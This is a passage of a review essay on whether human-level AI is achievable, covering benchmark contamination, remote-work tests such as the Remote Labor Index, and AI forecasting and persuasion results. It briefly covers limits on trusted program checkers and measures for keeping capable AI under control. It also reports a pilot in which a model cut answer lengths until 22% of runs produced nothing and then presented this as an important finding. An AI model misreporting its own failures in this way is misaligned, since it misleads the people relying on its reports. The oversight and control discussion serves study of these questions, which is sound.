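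They also relax the requirement of perfect accuracy. Suppose *A* gives probabilities that must be within 0.25 of the truth whenever it doesn't abstain. If *A* always finishes, there is still a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% and on which *A* always abstains.

People can't have all three properties either. Suppose Alice never gives a false answer, and someone asks her, "Will you avoid answering yes to this question?" If she says yes, she is wrong. If she says no, she has avoided answering yes, so she is also wrong. She has to stay silent, and everyone who trusts her then knows that the right answer was yes. By the definition above, Alice doesn't have human-level reasoning, because they can solve a problem that she can't. The definition requires a system to match every person on every problem, which is much stricter than requiring it to be about as good as a typical person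 at most tasks.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their examples are worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. An AI that made occasional mistakes, as every employee does, would not count as accurate, so the theorem would not limit its reasoning. The result matters more for oversight, because it also holds for checking whether a program will ever do something harmful, provided the checker does nothing harmful itself. No accurate and trusted checker can therefore clear every safe program, and the ones it must abstain on include programs that consult the checker. People would need to examine those in some other way, perhaps with a second system, which would also be unable to judge some programs.

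### How far to trust the test scores

None of these arguments shows that learning machines cannot reach human level, so the evidence has to come from actual machines. Much of that evidence is scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger argument when they say that these scores are unreliable.

Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems from public GitHub projects. A program solves a problem if its code passes the project's own tests. Developers mostly reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, and the top systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using the subset. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found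 that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory because of *contamination*, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data.

Contamination raises a system's score above its real ability, while tests that reject correct work lower it. About 82 problems in the audit were flawed, or 16% of the set. If all of them rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer who had never seen the problems would score about 84%. So a score of 80% might come from an excellent programmer or from a mediocre one who had memorized some of the solutions.

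SWE-bench Pro was an attempt to limit contamination, partly by using code that isn't public. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it was released in 2025, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith find the gap striking, but they concede that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so nobody can tell from the two figures how much of the gap is due to memorization.

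Tests of knowledge have similar problems. Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions in training. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of such contamination. When AI models judge answers, they tend to prefer longer ones, and they give weight to citations and neat formatting whether or not the content is right. On Chatbot Arena, where the public chooses between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

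Landgrebe and Smith relate this to Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that the audits weaken the evidence that machines have general ability, but are not evidence that machines lack it. In a footnote they even describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully.

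They predict that machines will fail on problems that are new, constantly renewed and hard to train for, because machines can't cope with sequences that are absent from their training material. This prediction can be checked, though not with a contaminated benchmark. A problem that nobody had solved before the machine did is a much better test, since its solution can't have been in the training data.

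### What LeCun and Marcus think is missing

Two of the best-known critics of language models make a more limited claim than Landgrebe and Smith. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published his main paper on the subject in 2022, argue that language models won't match people because such models lack particular abilities that a different design could supply.

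LeCun argues that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things work that a system can use to predict the results of its actions and so to plan. Guerzhoy classes this as a claim about learning. Given the universal approximation theorems, a big enough network could probably contain a world model, so the dispute is over whether it can acquire one from text. In an early prediction of this kind, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no model trained purely on language would be able to complete "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 got wrong. The prediction failed, as GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, released the same year, could do simple sums.

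LeCun also argues that errors build up as a language model writes its answer one word (or part of a word) at a time. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 5,000-word answer stays on course less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that no error can be undone. People writing long programs make far more than one mistake per thousand words, but they run the program and fix what doesn't work.

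Several results from 2026 that Genewein and colleagues list bear on both arguments. An AI system converted about 500,000 lines of code for Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Errors that couldn't be undone would have ruined such a job early on. Another system found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that would let an ordinary user take control of a machine. Finding such a flaw requires working out what the code will do in circumstances its programmers never considered, which takes a sort of world model, though one of software. Neither result shows whether the systems understand physical events, such as how a stack of plates falls. That matters less for remote work, which mostly involves software and documents, than for a job like plumbing.

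Marcus argues that language models can't reason reliably with symbols, as people do in algebra or logic, and that they fail when a problem differs from their training data. He has made the second point about neural networks since 1998. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, reported by R&D World, he described models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant and that drew five hands when asked for three. He called large language models "deeply flawed imitators".

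The strongest evidence against him comes from mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI produced in one batch. Many of the manuscripts include a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A correct proof of a new theorem takes long chains of symbolic reasoning, and an AI cannot produce one by recalling the answer. Such proofs also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction. However, Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement means what its author intended, and the manuscripts without a Lean version may contain errors. Mathematics is also a closed system with fixed rules, so a new theorem is weak evidence about conversation and other settings in which the context keeps changing, which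 are Landgrebe and Smith's main concern.

AI models still fail at some simple tasks. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told an interviewer in 2026 that its models were superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones. Marcus takes such failures to show that the design is wrong. They could also be expected of any system with very uneven abilities, and we can't predict from them which tasks machines will still fail at in a few years. They would still matter to an employer, because a worker who is brilliant on most days but sometimes sends a customer a dangerous wiring diagram needs constant supervision.

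Marcus also argues that developers can't count on more data and compute to fix these problems. He says scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its data and compute, are only observed trends, and he compares them to Moore's law, which he says ran out. He cites Meta's Llama 4 as a model that fell below the trend, and he found GPT-5 merely okay. Richard Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that methods which exploit more computation win in the long run, has since praised Marcus's criticism of language models. Marcus is right that the laws are empirical. Genewein and colleagues agree that simple versions sometimes break down, and they allow that present methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. But Marcus's examples don't show that present methods have already reached those limits. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, the compute that a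 dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-domain measure of Hendrycks and colleagues.

Marcus recommends a hybrid whose parts work in different ways, as he thinks the parts of the mind do. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, a specialised program that predicts the structures of biological molecules. A language model that writes proofs for Lean to check, or runs its code and reads the error messages, is already partly a hybrid. So LeCun and Marcus may be right that predicting text isn't enough by itself, but the systems developers now build could still reach human level, because they also learn from results and use tools that reason with symbols.

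## Remote work as the test of human-level AI, 2024 to 2026

If no proof rules out human-level machines, researchers can test how close today's systems are by giving them jobs to do. In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at OpenAI, described the machine he expected, a *drop-in remote worker* that would join a company much as a new employee does. It would read the company's documents, message colleagues, use the same software as they do, and work alone for weeks to finish a project. He thought developers could plausibly build one by about 2027.

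Aschenbrenner expected AI's economic value to jump once "drop-in" systems arrived, because firms could fit them into existing jobs. A chatbot is most useful to firms that rearrange their work around it, which most firms are slow to do. If he is right, small economic effects before drop-in systems arrive are little evidence that those systems are far off. Testing AI on the work itself provides better evidence.

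### If AI did all remote work and nothing else

Robots have improved more slowly than language models, so AI may take over desk work long before it can clean a house. To estimate what that would do to the American economy, Epoch AI used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort the job tasks in a Department of Labor database. It found that people could do about 34% of the tasks remotely, but that the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. An earlier study by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, but they were asking what people could manage during a pandemic, when people accepted lower standards.

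The effect on output depends mostly on how well remote work can take the place of in-person work. Epoch AI used a standard formula from economics:

$$Y=A\left[\alpha R^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

*Y* is output, *R* is the amount of remote work, *N* is the amount of in-person work, *A* is technology and α is remote work's initial share, 0.34. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. If σ is below 1, automated work shrinks as a share of the economy. This happened to farming, which now makes up only 1 to 2% of American output. If σ is above 1, automated work grows in importance, as British textiles did after powered looms arrived.

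Epoch AI assumed that half of the displaced remote workers would move to in-person jobs. If *R* and *N* both start at 1, *N* then rises to about 1.26, and the formula gives these multiples of present output:

| σ | Remote work × 10 | Remote work × 100 | Remote work × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 31 | 300 |

Epoch AI treated 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound and thought 10 more realistic. It concluded that output would very likely more than double and would probably grow tenfold. Tenfold growth over a decade would average more than 25% a year. Increasing remote work 100 to 1,000 times would require tens of billions of digital workers, far more than the 320 million copies in Karnofsky's example.

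In the top row, nearly all the gain comes from the first tenfold increase. After that, the economy has plenty of software and legal advice but is short of nurses and builders. If each kind of work earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, then after a hundredfold increase in-person work would receive over 99% of all income in the top row and less than 4% in the bottom row.

The evidence for a high σ is fairly weak. Epoch AI pointed out that about a third of American workers moved to remote work in 2020, while output fell by only about 9%, less than many economists had predicted. But an accountant who works from home is still doing accountancy, so the shift is little evidence that extra accountancy could replace nursing. Epoch AI acknowledged that the figures might only mean that people can do more tasks remotely than it had thought, and replied that AI could then take over more of the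 economy. It could, but the remaining tasks would still limit growth if σ were low. If half of all work were remote and σ were 0.5, output would triple at most.

Epoch AI also used studies of how easily graduates and less educated workers can replace each other, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Most of the 682 estimates in one review lie between 1 and 3, and a correction for selective publication suggests a value nearer 4. Those studies cover modest changes in the number of graduates, and nobody has observed a thousandfold increase in any kind of worker. A doubling of output is therefore much better supported than a tenfold rise.

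In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo considered a more extreme case in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguished bottleneck tasks, which are necessary for growth, from supplementary tasks that an economy can do without. Once computers do every bottleneck task, output grows with the supply of compute and labour's share of income falls towards zero, even if people keep some supplementary work. Automating remote work alone would not have this result if any physical task were a bottleneck.

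### The Remote Labor Index

Those estimates assume that machines can do remote work. The most direct test of that assumption is the Remote Labor Index, which the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the organisers collected work from 358 verified freelancers and narrowed an initial 550 projects to those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality.

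Each project comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer started with, the finished work, and a record of how long it took and what it cost. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, describes some of the ten public projects. One was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another was to arrange *Singing in the Rain* for a particular list of instruments. The average project took 29 hours and cost about $600, or roughly $21 an hour, but the median price was $200.

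An AI system gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three trained evaluators then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The majority verdict counts, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because high agreement is expected when almost every project fails.

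The Index excludes physical work, jobs whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that requires direct contact with the client, such as tutoring or customer service. Its projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Evaluators also have to be able to see or hear the result, so the sample is weighted towards design, video, audio and architecture. The Index doesn't test finding out what colleagues want, which would take up much of a drop-in remote worker's day.

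### From six projects to ninety-nine

The best system at the launch, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to a client's standard. The July 2026 scores in the table below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November scores come from the public ranking of 10 November, as reported by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The last column gives the percentages as numbers of projects.

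| Date | System | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

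Some reports from July, including Import AI (2026), give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, and the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22.

Part of the rise in scores up to July came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. By July, each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics chip when it needed one. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent poor work back for revision. The spending limit rose from $30 to $50 a project, and to $150 for Fable 5. But Opus 4.5 scored under 4% even with much more time and software than the first systems had. In the same July tests, Fable 5 scored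 nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, though with three times the spending limit. Better models therefore probably account for much of the improvement.

The jump in November depends on a single model. Fable 5.1 passed 43 projects and Fable 5.2 passed 99, while no rival passed more than 51. If the projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5.2's score would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so chance doesn't explain its lead. (Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by one project, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.) Fable 5.2 has no such lead on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives Fable 5.2's score as 51.4%, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 41.4%. Fable 5.2 may be unusually good at design and multimedia projects and only slightly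 better than its rivals at other office work.

At the launch, Scale Labs found that about 46% of the failed projects were amateurish, 36% were incomplete, 18% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files, and 15% had parts that didn't match, such as a house that changed shape between two drawings. Some projects failed in more than one way. The systems did best at sound effects, logos, reports and finding data. Welingelichte Kringen reports that projects with many files that must be consistent are still the hardest.

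The Center for AI Safety announced in November that the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen points out that a percentage can't keep doubling. At that rate the score would pass 100% in March 2027. It has to level off before then, and the trend so far doesn't show whether it will do so at 60% or 95%.

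Cost also affects whether anyone would use these systems. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every attempt, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each accepted project would cost about $360 under the same limit. A client would also have to pay someone to check which projects were acceptable.

Checking this work automatically is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that agreed with people about earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge or client would have to open the model in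 the right program to notice this.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Freelance design projects are only a small part of remote work. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on 30 tasks from each of 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. Professionals wrote the tasks, which take about seven hours on average. Graders compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported in October 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals. By February 2026, graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons and called another 14% ties.

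The best score on the Remote Labor Index that month was about 4%, although its pass mark is similar to GDPval's. GDPval's tasks are shorter and mostly require documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle much better than they handle video or 3D models. Each prompt also includes the information the task needs or a reason to look it up. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if those months were still to come, and a system with web access can look up what happened.

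OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This is OpenAI's own result on a private test, so it deserves less weight than a score outsiders can check.

APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The relevant documents are mixed in with duplicates, half-finished files and papers about other clients, as they might be in a real office. An AI judge checks the answers against a list of facts. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%. Brand and Burnham think this score may understate what models can do, because the test made them use 79 unfamiliar tools, many of which only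 repackage ordinary programming tools that the models probably use better directly. The test's designers also revised tasks to make them harder for AI, so typical tasks in these professions may be easier than those in the test.

### Long tasks and reliable workers

The research nonprofit METR estimates a model's time horizon by recording how long people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to those times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5's 50% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, at 214 minutes, before a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

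Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. Suppose a job has ten steps and a system gets each one right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent and every one matters, the chance that the whole job is right is

$$0.8^{10}\approx 0.11.$$

To get nine jobs in ten right, the system would have to get each step right about 99% of the time. It can do much better if it catches its own mistakes. If it caught every failed step and retried it once, each step would succeed 96% of the time and the whole job 66%. If it caught only half of its failures, the whole job would succeed 28% of the time. Catching mistakes may be why the agent that criticised drafts improved results on the Remote Labor Index.

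The Center for AI Safety found in July that success on the Index stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional needed increased, whereas this simple model predicts that it would fall. The AI models couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, yet they could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. Each AI model had passed at most 38 projects, too few to rule out a modest effect of length. Still, a time horizon of 16 hours in software clearly doesn't mean that a system can do every remote task that takes a person two days.

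Employers also care whether a system that succeeds once will succeed the next time. The AA-AnalystAgent test asks for figures from real spreadsheets and reports. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it never got the others right, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. Even at 92.5%, its mistakes would be spread unpredictably across more than a third of the questions.

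### Why finished projects are not a job

Brand and Burnham think even very high scores on the Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not show that AI can do a whole job. In all three tests, a system receives fixed instructions, works alone and hands in its work once. At a company, someone has to decide what is worth doing, find out what a client really wants, follow the company's policies and respond to criticism. Brand and Burnham expect AI that does well on the tests to change office jobs as it has changed programming, so that people spend less time doing tasks and more time assigning and checking them.

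This objection concerns the tests and gives no reason to think that the missing abilities are beyond machines. One way to check for those abilities is to test AI on an employer's own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced nothing, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing.

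Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others. None met the standard for an employee, including the model that satisfied a reasonable client on 41% of freelance projects. The test slightly understates what AI can do, however, because Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If the researchers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, models will always fail the remaining ones, however much of the job they have taken over.

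Most jobs also include things no desk worker could do from home. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by the management professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, points out that "using a computer" is one task among many in most jobs. Epoch AI's figure of 13% of occupations supports him. A perfect remote worker could therefore take over a third of the tasks in the economy and still replace relatively few people outright. To replace more, employers would first have to divide jobs up differently, which Aschenbrenner's worker was supposed to make unnecessary.

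### Jobs and adoption

Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic effects lag behind its scores because work that meets 65% of a standard still needs a person to fix it, and that people will hand over a task once AI crosses the threshold for it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* also notes that GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval while the economic effects stayed muted.

Freelance writing fits this account less well, because a machine can take work from people long before it matches them. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) cites a study of nearly two million job postings in 61 countries, which found that demand for freelance writing fell by about 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. Yet Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as only Emerging, well below a skilled professional. Some clients evidently preferred worse writing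 that cost almost nothing, or did the writing themselves with the chatbot.

The market for cheap freelance work has continued to shrink. Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less, a group that includes at least half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Fiverr, a rival marketplace, had 2.4 million active buyers in September 2026, down from 3.3 million a year earlier. Multiplying buyers by spending per buyer gives a fall in total spending of 18%, from about $1.09 billion to about $900 million, although IT Business Net says the money hasn't vanished because spending per buyer rose by 12.9% to $373. On Upwork, the larger of the two, total volume fell by only about 4%. Neither company's figures separate the effect of AI from that of competitors or a weak economy.

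Some of the demand has moved to other work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies benefit from the impression that AI creates work. AI-related projects bring in roughly $330 million a year on Upwork, less than a tenth of its volume.

Firms that adopt AI don't always save time either. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. In the previous month, forty per cent had received poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to redo. The survey predates the systems of 2026, but those systems can still produce a convincing picture of a bathroom that isn't in the 3D model. Such mistakes take longer to find than obvious ones.

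This market evidence cannot settle whether human-level AI is feasible, since clients may replace people with something worse and firms may be slow to adopt something better. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is more informative. The best score went from six acceptable projects to 99 within thirteen months, and memorised answers probably explain little of that rise because all but ten of the projects are private. This is strong evidence that present methods can produce professional work in several trades, which makes it hard to argue that learning machines are limited to crude imitation.

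Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Jones in 2025 that people and AI together would do better than either alone, but that "as with chess it will eventually be more efficient to use AIs alone." This now looks likely for self-contained projects but more doubtful for whole jobs. The best systems still fail at Epoch AI's ordinary work, and no system in these tests has done one job for months, working with colleagues who change their minds and dealing with the consequences of its own mistakes.

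## Whether ability beyond the human level still brings power, 2025 to 2026

All the tests of remote work use a professional's standard as the pass mark, so they can't show what a system would gain by going far beyond it. If extra ability soon stops helping in forecasting, persuasion and politics, as it does in noughts and crosses but not in chess, a superintelligence would have little more power in them than a good professional has. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that many important tasks are like this.

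### Power in place of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society much as electricity and the internet did, over decades. Researchers may improve AI suddenly, but companies then have to build applications and customers have to learn to use them, and each side learns slowly from the other. They think this would hold back the effects of AI even if research sped up without limit.

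Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the thing to measure is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have almost the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

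Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as two steps, in which growing capability gives a system power and the powerful system then escapes control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. Writers who fear superintelligence mostly expect power to follow, so they try to give the system good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from getting power, by restricting what they can access, monitoring what they do and building in automatic shutdowns. This is much easier if people using AI can match whatever the systems do.

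Their comparison with our ancestors shows that equally intelligent people can have very different amounts of power, but not that greater intelligence would add no power. Humans had to invent the tools, which chimpanzees never did. If a system invented tools much faster than people do, it would gain power in the way their argument describes.

The comparison with AI-assisted people has a different problem. Someone who gets an answer from an AI can pass it on unchanged, so the pair can hardly do worse than the AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a chess player with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. But a person who only passes on answers depends entirely on the AI's honesty. Who holds the power therefore depends on whether people still add something or can at least check the AI's answers.

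Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because human slowness is decisive there. In the few real-world tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people keep overall control. They think people already perform close to the limit in many other tasks, because most of the remaining error is irreducible. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

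### How much error can anyone remove?

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster faces many events that are each truly 70% likely, and she knows it. She says 0.7 every time. When the event happens, her error is 0.3² = 0.09, and when it doesn't, her error is 0.7² = 0.49. Her average is

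$$0.7\times 0.09+0.3\times 0.49=0.21.$$

No forecaster, however intelligent, can expect to do better on those events. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

$$p(1-p)+(f-p)^2,$$

and only the second part depends on skill. Someone who says 60% scores 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. Perfect knowledge of the odds is worth only 0.04 over total ignorance, and only 0.01 over a fairly good guess.

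However, what counts as the true probability depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose that half of these events are really 90% likely and half are 50% likely, and that someone who reads more can tell which are which. Her scores on the two halves are 0.09 and 0.25, for an average of 0.17. She has removed error that looked irreducible, although the events haven't changed. For a weather forecast more than about 15 days ahead, the extra information is practically impossible to get. For an election, it may be in regional newspapers and old voting records that nobody has time to read. So the argument also requires that trained people already use nearly all the information that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this but haven't measured it.

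Small improvements can also be worth a lot. If a market gives an event a 92% chance and a forecaster is correctly certain it will happen, her Brier score on that event is better than the market's by less than 0.01. But she can pay 92 cents for a contract that pays out a dollar, a return of almost 9%. Winning thirty such bets in a row, and reinvesting everything each time, would multiply her money by about twelve. In a contest, power depends on being less wrong than the other side, which is possible even when both are close to the limit.

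### Forecasting

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared language models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best model in the sample had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test.

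The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better by discussing and revising. Good Judgment sells such forecasts, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out, but the institute itself acknowledges that its extrapolation gets less reliable with time.

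Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, where the price sums up many people's bets on an event, and the systems may see that price. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so it was practically copying them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the test reliably beat the price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest were the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median. This is some evidence for a ceiling, since neither the best people nor the best machine clearly improved on the market price, but there may also have been too few questions to detect a small advantage.

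Live competitions avoid the problem of old human forecasts. On 5 September 2026 an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Questions included whether Brent crude would reach certain prices and whether American states would restrict data centres. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only about four months. The result shows that AI can beat strong individuals over a season, which is a weaker achievement than beating a team.

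Metaculus also runs a direct test against teams. It selects ten professional forecasters, called Pros, and compares their combined forecasts with those of a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
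| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The bots have almost caught up with people, but the table doesn't show whether they will now level off. The p-value that Wilson gives implies a margin of error of about six points either way for the summer, so the bots could be stuck at the human level or already slightly past it. Using more bots didn't help by itself, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Individual people took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

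The Pros are close to the comparison group that Narayanan and Kapoor want. They work as a team, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports that they also use language models. The review cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. AI has beaten individual forecasters but only tied with a team that has tools, so the forecasting prediction has held so far.

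It may not last long. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that the bots are not near their ceiling. They still can't open some web pages that people read easily, which should be fixable. They can also do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system worked through election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. Research like this lets a forecaster take a group of events that all seemed 70% likely and separate those that are 90% likely from those that are 50% likely.

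An AI could be excellent at forecasting politics and still be a mediocre strategist, because someone seeking power also has to know what would happen *if* he did something. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts told the blog that AI was probably still worse at them than the top superforecasters.

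### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI persuasion against experts. In four experiments, 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 typed conversations with either a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

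The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The human persuaders moved them less:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
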